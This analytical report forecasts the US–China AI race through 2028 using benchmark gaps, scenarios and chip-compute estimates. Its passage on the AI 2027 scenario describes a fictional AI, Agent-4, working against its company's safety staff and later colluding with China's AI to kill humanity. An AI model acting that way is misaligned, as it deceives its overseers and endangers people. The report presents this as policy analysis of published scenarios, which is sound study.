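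Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whichever country they come from. It found that the best open models had trailed by an average of 8 ECI points and four months since January 2026. These figures look inconsistent, because at the long-run pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points should take 6.9 months (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

This is because the frontier doesn't rise steadily. On 17 November 2025 the best model was GPT-5 Pro, with 150.3 points, and the frontier had barely moved since August. Gemini 3 Pro came out the next day and scored 153.1. By 5 March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro had 158.6. The closed frontier gained 8 points in three and a half months, about twice the usual pace.

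Kimi K2.6, an open model, came out on 20 April, 7.6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. At 14 points a year, that is a gap of six and a half months. But the frontier first reached K2.6's level on 18 November, so the backward-looking gap was only five months. Measured the same way, the gap was 5.7 months for Kimi K2.5 in January and 4.6 months for Zhipu's GLM-5.1 in April. These three gaps average about five months, not four, so Epoch AI's rule must produce slightly shorter gaps, perhaps by treating scores within the margin of error as equal.

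Epoch AI illustrates the 8 points with the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months. An 8-point gap has therefore represented from three and a half to eight and a half months of progress, depending on when frontier models crossed it.

The closed developers were at the open developers' current level about four months ago. The open developers are 8 points behind, and at Moonshot's average pace of 13.8 points a year, they would take seven months to reach the closed developers' current level. Forecasts for 2028 should use the seven-month figure, because the four-month lag doesn't measure how quickly the open developers are improving.

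### The predicted catch-up with Mythos Preview

A forward-looking gap needs a target. scaling01 chose Claude Mythos Preview, and counted from its restricted release on 7 April 2026. The model had no official ECI score, so scaling01 estimated one of 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. Extending the trend line for all Chinese models gave a catch-up date of 7 March 2027, and so a forward-looking gap of 11 months. The individual trends of the two fastest Chinese companies gave earlier dates:

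| Trend | Central date for reaching 161 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |
| All Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |

No Chinese model had reached 161 in Epoch AI's data of 1 September. Moonshot's K3 was closest, followed by Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 156.4. K3's official score was 3.7 points short of 161, a gain that takes Moonshot 97 days at its average pace. Counting from K3's launch, Moonshot would have reached 161 on 21 October, two days before it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro.

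The score needed to match Mythos Preview has probably changed too. When scaling01 wrote, Fable 5 had an ECI score of 160, and by September Epoch AI had revised it to 162.5. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is a smaller relative of Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview's score should rise by the same amount, matching it now takes about 163.5 points, which Moonshot would reach on 26 December at its average pace.

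The prediction is therefore on track, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may already have fulfilled it. The model scores above Fable 5 on the Progress Index, but Artificial Analysis' tests have generally rated Kimi models more highly than the ECI has. Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have no ECI score yet. An ECI score of 161 would fulfill the prediction as scaling01 wrote it, and 164 would also meet the moved target.

If Kimi K3.1 Pro falls short, the next attempt might not come soon. In late November, EconoTimes reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, might not launch until 2027, and that Moonshot's next model could be a year or more away. The trend lines assume that releases continue at their earlier rate.

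### What distorts the comparison

All of these measures compare models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before any outside organisation did. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 argues that American developers hold back more, partly out of legal caution about hacking and weapons risks, and that their longer safety testing could add another month. If so, the actual American lead is larger than the measured one, though nobody outside the companies can check by how much.

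Developers also choose which results to publish, which makes their own tables a poor basis for ranking models. Moonshot launched K3 with results on 35 benchmarks, beating Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Vision or agent tasks made up 24 of the 35, and scaling01 found no tests of long documents, cyber or biological skills, or serious mathematics. The published scores may still be accurate. Moonshot reported 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Artificial Analysis later measured 67.2%.

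Training to the test is harder to detect. A developer can train a model on public questions, or very similar tasks, until its score rises more than its ability. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tests with hidden questions or answers "to prevent gaming". Such tests make up 60% of version 5 of its index. The gap between open and closed models then widened from 3 points to 12, as one would expect if Chinese developers had been training for the public tests.

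But version 5 also contains more science, which would have hurt Kimi K3.1 Pro anyway, and K3 did well on a private test. AA-Briefcase sets long office projects with thousands of input files, none of them public. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked K3 second on it, with an Elo rating of 1,543 against Fable 5's 1,574. Moonshot could not have practised on those questions, so the result reflects real skill, though some of that skill may have come from distillation.

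Even mild benchmark contamination can distort estimates of how far ahead the leader is, even when it barely changes the ranking. In *The Price of Intelligence*, a study of AI prices, Zhu (2026) estimated models' capabilities from thousands of benchmark scores, then repeated the estimate without the benchmarks that models may have seen in training. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998. But the distances between models, which any estimate of the lead in months depends on, changed enough to shift the estimated yearly fall in prices by 0.49 log points.

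Old tests can also distort measurements of the lead. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for models of every period, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. Once the leaders score close to 100% on a test, their measured lead can only shrink. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, for this reason.

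Safety measures can lower scores on either side. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's safety system passed about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5 still came first, but users with unrestricted access would have had a slightly better model. Moonshot deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. So a low cyber score for that model would be weak evidence about what Moonshot can build.

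Finally, most rankings ignore cost and speed. K3 placed second on AA-Briefcase, but it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Kimi K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens to complete the old Artificial Analysis index, compared with a median of 87 million for comparable models. The American model Opus 5.5 scored 35 on version 5 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. That 23-point range is nearly double the gap between the two countries, so a comparison at equal cost could look quite different from one at maximum effort.

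### The gap in December 2026

In November Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 an ECI score of 174. Epoch AI's September trend had allowed for a new frontier model of between 164 and 174 at that point, so Fable 5.2 was at the very top of the expected range. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best-documented Chinese challenger:

| Measure | Chinese model | American leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5, 27 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 12 points |
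| Progress Index, 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 337 | Claude Fable 5.2, 368 | 3 months, backward-looking |
| ECI, official scores only, 5 December | Kimi K3, 157 | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | 9 months, backward-looking |
| ECI, if Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 161 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 161 | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | 7 months backward-looking, 11 months forward-looking |

The nine-month figure is too high because it excludes all Chinese companies' releases since the summer, though an auditor who accepts only official scores could still use it. The last row is an estimate based on the assumption that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on K3 at Moonshot's usual pace. GPT-5.5 Pro passed 161 on 23 April, seven and a half months before 5 December.

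That estimate is sensitive to small changes in Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. The best score in Epoch AI's September data was Fable 5's 162.5, so if K3.1 Pro turns out to score 163, the first American model to reach its level came out around the start of September at the earliest. The backward-looking gap would then be about three months, the same as on the Progress Index. A difference of two ECI points, which is less than the margin of error on a single model, is therefore enough to change the gap from seven months to three. A reasonable single figure is five months, with a range of three to nine.

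The forward-looking gap is longer and depends less on this detail. At its average pace, Moonshot would go from 161 points on 23 October to 174 in early October 2027, almost 11 months after Fable 5.2 came out. Starting from 163 would bring that date forward by less than two months. The difference between the two measures matters for Anthropic's two versions of 2028, because the American lead is now only a few months looking back, but close to the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for when measured by how long China would need to catch up.

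Two companies also hold most of the American lead. In version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50 points, only 4 ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Epoch AI's September data, K3 had been level with Google's best listed model and slightly ahead of the best from xAI and Meta. If Anthropic and OpenAI both had setbacks, the American lead over China could shrink to almost nothing without any Chinese breakthrough.

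## Setting out the rival scenarios

By the end of 2028 the American lead of about five months could have grown or disappeared, and a war or a treaty could have changed the contest altogether. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one such future and implies no probability. To assign probabilities that add up to 100%, a forecaster needs scenarios that do not overlap and that together leave little out. Few published scenarios were written for this purpose. Anthropic wrote its two to argue for tighter chip controls, and the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, wrote its latest to argue for a treaty.

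### Six scenarios and a sorting rule

The table gives a test for each of six scenarios. The forecaster starts at the top and chooses the first scenario whose test is met on 31 December 2028. Leads are measured by the ECI scores of released models, as in the earlier question about countries.

| Scenario | Test |
|---|---|
| Shock | War or blockade has stopped most chip exports from Taiwan for three months, a funding collapse has made two of the ten leading developers cancel frontier training, or a government has taken control of one of the ten |
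| Pacing | Laws, a treaty or a joint commitment by developers have held back frontier training for at least six months in total |
| Third force | The best model comes from outside the United States and China, or from a laboratory that several governments run together |
| Chinese overtaking | The best Chinese model is at least 3 points above the best American one |
| Wide American lead | The best model is American, and American models reached the level of the best foreign one at least 12 months earlier |
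| Close contest | Anything else, including a tie |

The order of the scenarios prevents double counting. If a blockade of Taiwan lets a Chinese developer overtake, the outcome counts only as a shock. The shock and pacing scenarios describe why the contest changed, so a forecaster still has to ask who would lead in each.

The five-month lag could approach the 12-month border between a close contest and a wide American lead even if the gap in scores stayed the same. Claude Fable 5.2 is about 13 ECI points above the estimated score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the lag is short only because American models climbed those 13 points in under seven months. If both countries now gained 14 points a year, the same gap would equal a lag of 11 months. A slightly bad year for Moonshot or a slightly good one for Anthropic could then push the lag past 12 months.

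### The American lead widens to a year or more

Anthropic's *2028* gives the fullest account of how this could happen. Chinese developers with few chips can run few experiments, so they find fewer ways to make training more efficient than American developers do. The better American models then do more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound until a model released in the United States in 2028 has no Chinese equal before 2029 or 2030. The comparable forward-looking gap today is 11 months.

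To get there, Anthropic wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, close the loophole for remote access, and restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools. It also wants a law making clear that unauthorised distillation of American models is illegal, and government help in selling American AI abroad. Nearly all of this would help Anthropic commercially, because it would weaken competitors that undercut its prices and, by its account, copy its outputs. Anthropic's confidence in the policies is therefore weak evidence that they would work as described, though they still could.

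In July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If he is right, distillation alone accounts for the difference between a close contest and a wide lead. Outsiders cannot check his estimate, and he gave it a day before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which scaling01 placed one to five months behind.

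A wide lead would become less likely if Washington licensed more chip sales to China or left remote access open through 2027. The strongest evidence against one would be a Chinese model less than six months behind at the end of 2027 despite a year of stricter controls, because that would suggest that chips and distillation matter less than Anthropic thinks.

### China stays a few months behind

In Anthropic's other scenario, Chinese developers keep distilling American models, renting American chips abroad and using American AI for their own research, while the US government loosens its controls on chips. Chinese models remain a few months behind American ones, but Chinese companies and government agencies adopt AI faster. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, running cheaper models that are good enough for most work.

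This scenario roughly matches the situation in 2026, apart from the gains in adoption and exports. Anthropic is therefore warning about the status quo continuing. Its online summary describes a greater danger, that Chinese companies might end up "even overtaking America", but they don't overtake it in the detailed scenario.

The two scenarios differ almost entirely in what Washington does. Chinese chipmaking stays weak in both, and neither includes a slowdown or a war. The pair is useful for arguing about export controls but covers only part of what could happen by 2028.

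Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, through several rounds of chip restrictions, which supports the scenario of a close contest. Copying could explain why the gap neither closes nor widens much, since a follower can learn from whatever the leader releases but has nothing left to copy once it catches up. It would count against this account if a year passed without any Chinese release matching an American model less than a year old, or if a Chinese model came first on tests with private questions, where a developer that relied on copying should not be able to lead.

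### A Chinese developer overtakes

Hardly anyone presents China overtaking the United States as the most likely outcome, and many who raise the possibility do so to argue for something else. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called China the country most likely to surpass the United States, in an essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", a claim that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) treats as typical of companies that want lighter regulation. scaling01, who had no such stake, found that the two countries' trends crossed in late 2027 on one index but never on the ECI.

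Chinese developers could take the lead by developing a training method that needs far fewer chips, or by getting a large supply of good Chinese chips. They could also take the lead if Anthropic and OpenAI both had disappointing training runs in the same year and Google did not take the lead instead.

A Chinese lab on course to overtake the leader in 2028 should be within 5 ECI points of the frontier by the end of 2027. Even from 5 points behind, it would need to gain 22 points in 2028 to lead by 3, if the leader gained its usual 14. Moonshot has averaged 13.8 a year. Anthropic reports that executives at top Chinese labs worry about falling further behind for lack of chips. If they still do at the end of 2027, or if the next models from Moonshot and Z.ai are delayed further, a Chinese lead would look less likely.

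### Developers or governments slow the frontier

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development, either by one country alone or by several in agreement. The outcome of *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depends on such a decision. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to help build the next. China is about six months behind, so it merges its best researchers into a national project and steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2. By autumn 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain's safety staff find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them when China is only about two months behind.

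In one ending, OpenBrain carries on because it fears losing the lead. Its AI later makes a deal with China's AI, and the two systems kill humanity in 2030. In the other ending, OpenBrain takes Agent-4 out of service and rebuilds from models whose reasoning people can read. The US government gives it the computing power of its American competitors so that it can stay ahead, and a small committee ends up controlling the most powerful technology in the world. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

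The United States is ahead in 2028 either way. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think the size of the lead matters because it determines whether the leader feels able to stop. In their scenario, OpenBrain's two-month lead was too small for it to stop comfortably.

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published its alternative, *AI 2040*, which is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, from 2030 to 2040. They make a deal that each can verify and that bans runaway self-improvement by AI systems. Several companies in several countries continue development, "scaling slowly and safely", according to the plan as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026). Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls a joint regulatory regime the linchpin. Kokotajlo told Semafor that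 the group were "not exactly de-growthers" and wanted the benefits of AI without the risks.

A deal with China is the hardest version of pacing to get, and the AI Futures Project has also worked on a domestic one. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, contains tentative proposals for US rules. A month later the idea gained a much more powerful supporter when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that developers had to slow down so that work on the risks could keep up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

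His second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), followed in November with principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five:

- risk assessments
- testing and audits
- evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees
- a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement
- pacing itself

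Anthropic also acted on its own. It delayed the pretraining of its next Claude model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

Critics question both the motive for Anthropic's proposed slowdown and its likely effect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the competition it wants to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei's first essay came out. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the current ranking. Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic delaying its next model, since its shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The most common objection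 is that a slowdown would help China, as Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Whether it is a gift depends on how much American developers slow down. At 14 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, roughly half the margin for a tie. But if American developers had cut their pace to 7 points a year from November 2026 while Moonshot kept to its average, Moonshot would draw level in September 2028, starting from an estimated 161 points. It might take longer, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to learn from.

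Anthropic's essay on 2028 argues for extending a lead, while Amodei's essays on pacing argue for slowing the leader. These positions seem to conflict, but Anthropic argues that a large lead makes it safer to slow down and strengthens America's bargaining position with China. However, a Chinese government that expected the United States to use a treaty to preserve its lead would have little reason to sign.

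Neither government has shown interest in a slowdown so far. Two days after the September appeal, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Trump called the campaign a conspiracy that helps China, that Chinese state media called it American containment, and that European governments ruled out a halt. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thinks major legislation or global cooperation is unlikely before a serious incident.

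An incident could quickly change the politics of September 2026, so they are a poor guide to 2028. Pacing will look less likely if Anthropic starts pretraining in January and no competitor adopts a delay of its own. It will look unlikely to matter by the end of 2028 if 2027 passes with neither US–Chinese talks on verifying a deal nor an American law that limits training.

### A shock redraws the field

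China claims Taiwan, the source of most advanced AI chips. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. They are less worried that the United States or China would bomb the other's data centres, since both have nuclear weapons and leaders tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction. That might change if one country's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

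A blockade would hurt the United States more than its position at the frontier suggests, because American developers depend on a steady supply of new chips from Taiwan, whereas China already has to manage with fewer. But it would not shut down existing data centres, so a crisis in late 2028 might do great economic damage without changing who has the best model on 31 December. A crisis in early 2027 could change that.

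A market collapse would be hardest on companies that depend on outside investors. Google and Meta can pay for research out of advertising, and Alibaba and ByteDance also have large businesses outside AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek have less other income to draw on. Because Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the American lead, a crash that affected both countries equally could still narrow that lead over China.

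Governments might also take over the laboratories. China does so in *AI 2027*, though DeepSeek was still raising billions from investors in October 2026. In a comment on the announcement of *AI 2040*, a reader argued that the work had overlooked a takeover by the US government. The reader's reasons were that the government has legal powers to direct private industry, that voters dislike AI companies, and that a president who thought superintelligence dangerous enough for a treaty with China would be unlikely to leave it to private companies. The argument is persuasive about the government's motive.

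It is less clear whether a takeover would help the United States lead. Merging the laboratories would pool their chips, but security rules might drive out foreign researchers. Abiri cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China.

Little advance evidence could rule out a shock. Normal chip shipments, successful funding rounds and an absence of government orders to developers all lower its probability, but only slowly, as the end of 2028 approaches.

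### A third country or a coalition reaches the front

All ten leading developers are American or Chinese, and Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories trying to build frontier AI. A third country would have to obtain chips, electricity and several hundred experienced researchers in two years, and then improve faster than companies that already have all three.

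The best-known proposal for a coalition would not produce a new leader. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called on democracies to share chips and chipmaking tools among themselves, deny them to adversaries and coordinate their safety rules. Each country would keep control of its own affairs, and the plan does not call for them to train a model together. If it worked, American developers would be the most likely to benefit.

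A more plausible route is for an American laboratory to move its headquarters abroad to escape a pacing law or a government takeover. Its models would then formally count as the new country's, because the 2028 question goes by where the parent company is headquartered. Without such a move, this scenario will be very unlikely if no developer outside the two countries is within a year of the frontier by the end of 2027.

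### Is there a race?

Most of these scenarios assume that the United States and China are competing for the same thing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, first circulated in 2025. He argues that the story of a race to superintelligence is largely a Western construction that has much more support in American speeches and company documents than in Chinese policy. A later paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues describes technology companies as "power brokers" in the contest. Rendall and colleagues, who cite both papers, agree that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

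One objection to Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is that Chinese officials and executives use competitive language too. Abiri quotes the computer scientist Gao Wen, who told readers of the *People's Daily* that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in the rivalry of major powers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive has said the company's main objective is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. But Gao's remark does little to weaken Ó hÉigeartaigh's case, because a government can want a strong AI industry without trying to build superintelligence first.

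A better reply, for a forecaster, is that a company or country can lead even if nobody is racing. Moonshot came close to the frontier as a start-up selling subscriptions, and it could go further without any decision by the Chinese government. American leaders' belief in a race can also create one, because if they act on it by cutting off China's chips, Chinese leaders have good reason to build their own.

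Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to be right about the Chinese government's aims. They make a state-led race for first place less likely, and should make an agreement easier to reach than American politicians assume. They have little bearing on the likelihood of a close contest, which requires only companies that want customers. Even if the Chinese government is not racing, it may refuse to sign a treaty, as state media's reaction to Amodei's proposal suggests.

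### Do early leads last?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether being first is worth anything if rivals catch up within months. People who expect leads to last usually point to the cost of data centres, export controls, and the difficulty of switching suppliers. Abiri counters with the record of 2024. The American lead over China fell from 9.3% to 1.7% in 13 months on Arena, and from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 within a year on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The price of a given level of performance was falling steeply, about two-thirds of new foundation models were open, and researchers took ideas with them when they changed jobs.

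The figures are weaker evidence than they look, since Arena percentages mean little and the best models were already close to the maximum score on MMLU. More recent evidence still supports part of the argument. On Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, Moonshot matched Claude Fable 5.1 only 52 days after its release. Amadori and colleagues quote an early Anthropic pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards, but there is little sign of that yet.

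But leading in one capability is different from leading frontier AI overall. Chinese developers have matched one American model after another since 2023, and American developers have stayed ahead throughout because each time they had already built a better model. Abiri shows that the United States cannot keep a capability to itself for long, but it does not follow that China will overtake it.

The main reply is that once AI systems do most AI research, the best systems will improve fastest and even a small lead will become impossible to close. Amadori and colleagues set out this view without endorsing it. Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI will reach a point where the leader can hold its advantage indefinitely.

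Suppose that progress doubles from 14 to 28 ECI points a year once a developer's models reach a certain level, and that the follower reaches that level five months after the leader and speeds up by just as much. The gap grows from 5.8 points to 11.7, but the follower is still five months behind. Automated research alone therefore doesn't lengthen the lag in months. The lag grows only if the leader has another advantage, such as more chips, or the follower loses something, such as access to the leader's models.

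If progress is very fast, a constant five-month lag could still be decisive. The leader's systems might be far more capable than human researchers while its rival's only roughly match them, and the leader might use those months to disable the rival's programme. Forecasters should therefore track the gap in points as well as in months, because a contest classed as close under the sorting rule could be very unequal in practice.

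### What to watch

An indicator is an observable quantity or event that helps show which scenario is more likely. Rising scores for American models are a poor indicator because they are equally consistent with a close contest and a wide lead.

| Scenario | Indicators in its favour | Indicators against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wide American lead | Congress restricts remote access to chips; the ECI gap stays above 14 points through 2027 | Washington licenses more chip sales; a Chinese model is less than six months behind at the end of 2027 despite tighter controls |
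| Close contest | Chinese releases keep matching American models less than a year old | A year passes without such a release; a Chinese model comes first on private tests |
| Chinese overtaking | A Chinese model is within 5 ECI points at the end of 2027; a Chinese developer trains a frontier model on Chinese chips | The gap is still above 5 points at the end of 2027; Chinese executives still complain of chip shortages |
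| Pacing | Competitors copy Anthropic's delay; Congress limits training; US and Chinese officials discuss verification | Anthropic starts pretraining in January and nobody else waits; 2027 ends with no law and no talks |
| Shock | Chip shipments from Taiwan fall; large funding rounds fail; a government uses emergency powers over a developer | Shipments, funding and private control continue as 2028 runs out |
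| Third force | A leading developer moves its headquarters; several governments fund a joint frontier laboratory | No developer outside the United States and China is within a year of the frontier at the end of 2027 |

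## Tracking chips and computing power

Most forecasts of which country will lead are based on compute, because it is the input China finds hardest to get. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire judges that China trails the United States only in chips, and equals or surpasses it in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. McGuire, a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, wrote the analysis in December 2025 to argue for keeping export controls. The Hudson Institute, another think tank, published Senate testimony from June 2026 that also calls compute the likely decisive factor.

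Compute is also easier to count than talent or ideas. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so customs records show roughly where the chips go. Because chips reach data centres months before anyone releases the models trained on them, they give forecasters an early signal.

A developer with more chips can train larger models and test more ideas. It can also run more copies of a finished model, which matters a lot if the copies do research. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025, but argued that the United States would keep an advantage because it owned far more chips. Chinese models did not catch up that year, but the argument about chips still holds, because a country with ten times the compute could run about ten times as many copies of an equally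 good model.

### Adding up a country's compute

A country's usable compute has four parts:

(chips made × performance per chip) + legal imports + smuggled chips + capacity rented abroad

The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak operations per second, at 8-bit precision, by the H100's, so a chip twice as fast counts as 2 H100e. The unit leaves out memory, networking and software, which also affect how much work a chip does in practice.

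Smuggling is the largest unknown in estimates of China's computing power. Epoch AI added up the publicly alleged diversions and got almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025, a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. That implies about 1.2 million H100e from legal and domestic sources. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100e for all smuggling, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China's total at the end of 2025 was therefore about 1.9 million H100e, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 million.

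ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate of 2.7 million also includes Western cloud capacity. The next day, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimated how much compute China's AI workloads would need and arrived at 2.8 million. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because the second author, a colleague of the first, already knew the first estimate and admitted to a lot of guessing.

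### Huawei against Nvidia

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so analysts use it to judge how far China could get without American ones. Epoch AI compared its expected output in 2026 with Nvidia's:

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Average performance per chip | 0.59 H100e | 3.9 H100e | 6.6 times |
| Total compute | 880,000 H100e | 23 million H100e | 26 times |

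Huawei's output is thus 3.8% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, it reaches only 6%.

Anthropic's essay on 2028 gives similar figures for Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. They come from McGuire's high case for Huawei, which assumes that the company makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice as many as in his median case. In the median case, Huawei's share is under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027. Anthropic used the high case, which is more favorable to China, but presented it simply as a forecast.

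The figure for 2027 also assumes that Nvidia keeps to its schedule. Its densest Rubin Ultra systems seem to have been delayed to 2028, which could leave Huawei with a slightly larger share in 2027 than McGuire expected.

Comparing Huawei only with Nvidia understates the American advantage, because Google also designs its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments at 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than twice what Huawei will make in all of 2026.

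Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and should reach 141,000 in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) calculates that its present capacity is 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. After the expansion, Horinger would have about 12% of Colossus 2's current capacity.

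### How large is the American advantage?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, a sevenfold American advantage. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is 18% by number of chips, because many of its chips are weak.

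Other estimates range from near parity to a 49-fold advantage, mostly because they count different things. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* estimates the current ratio. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* compares what the two countries own. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counted only chips made in 2026 and calculated how much its result depends on American policy.

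| Estimate | What it covers | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Compute delivered since 2022 | 7 times |
| AI Frontiers | Present compute | 9 to 12 times |
| Study that Anthropic cites | Access to compute if the US tightens controls | 11 times |
| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | Compute owned in 2026 | More than 20 times |
| IFP | Chips made in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 times |
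| IFP | Chips made in 2026, with unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 | 1.2 to 6.7 times |

The elevenfold figure is the hardest to use because Anthropic attributes it to "one study" without naming it, so readers cannot easily check the assumptions. It is also no higher than AI Frontiers' estimate of the ratio before any tightening of controls. Forecasters should treat it as another estimate of a roughly tenfold advantage, not as a measure of what new controls would achieve.

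Epoch AI's sevenfold figure has a different weakness. It is based on where chips are delivered, so chips that Alibaba rents in Malaysia do not count as Chinese. About 18% of new compute has gone to countries other than the United States and China. If Chinese companies used a quarter of it, China's effective share would be 14.5% and the American advantage would fall to fivefold.

### Memory limits China now

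An AI chip needs a processor with very fast memory beside it. The best kind, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor through thousands of tiny wires. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but by then Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Huawei's 2026 production shows how much it depends on that supply. Half of its 1.5 million chips use a slower type of memory also used in phones and laptops. Another 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Only 240,000, or 16%, use HBM made in China.

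Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is growing quickly from a low base. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose projections Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to go from 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Yet if Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, it would produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

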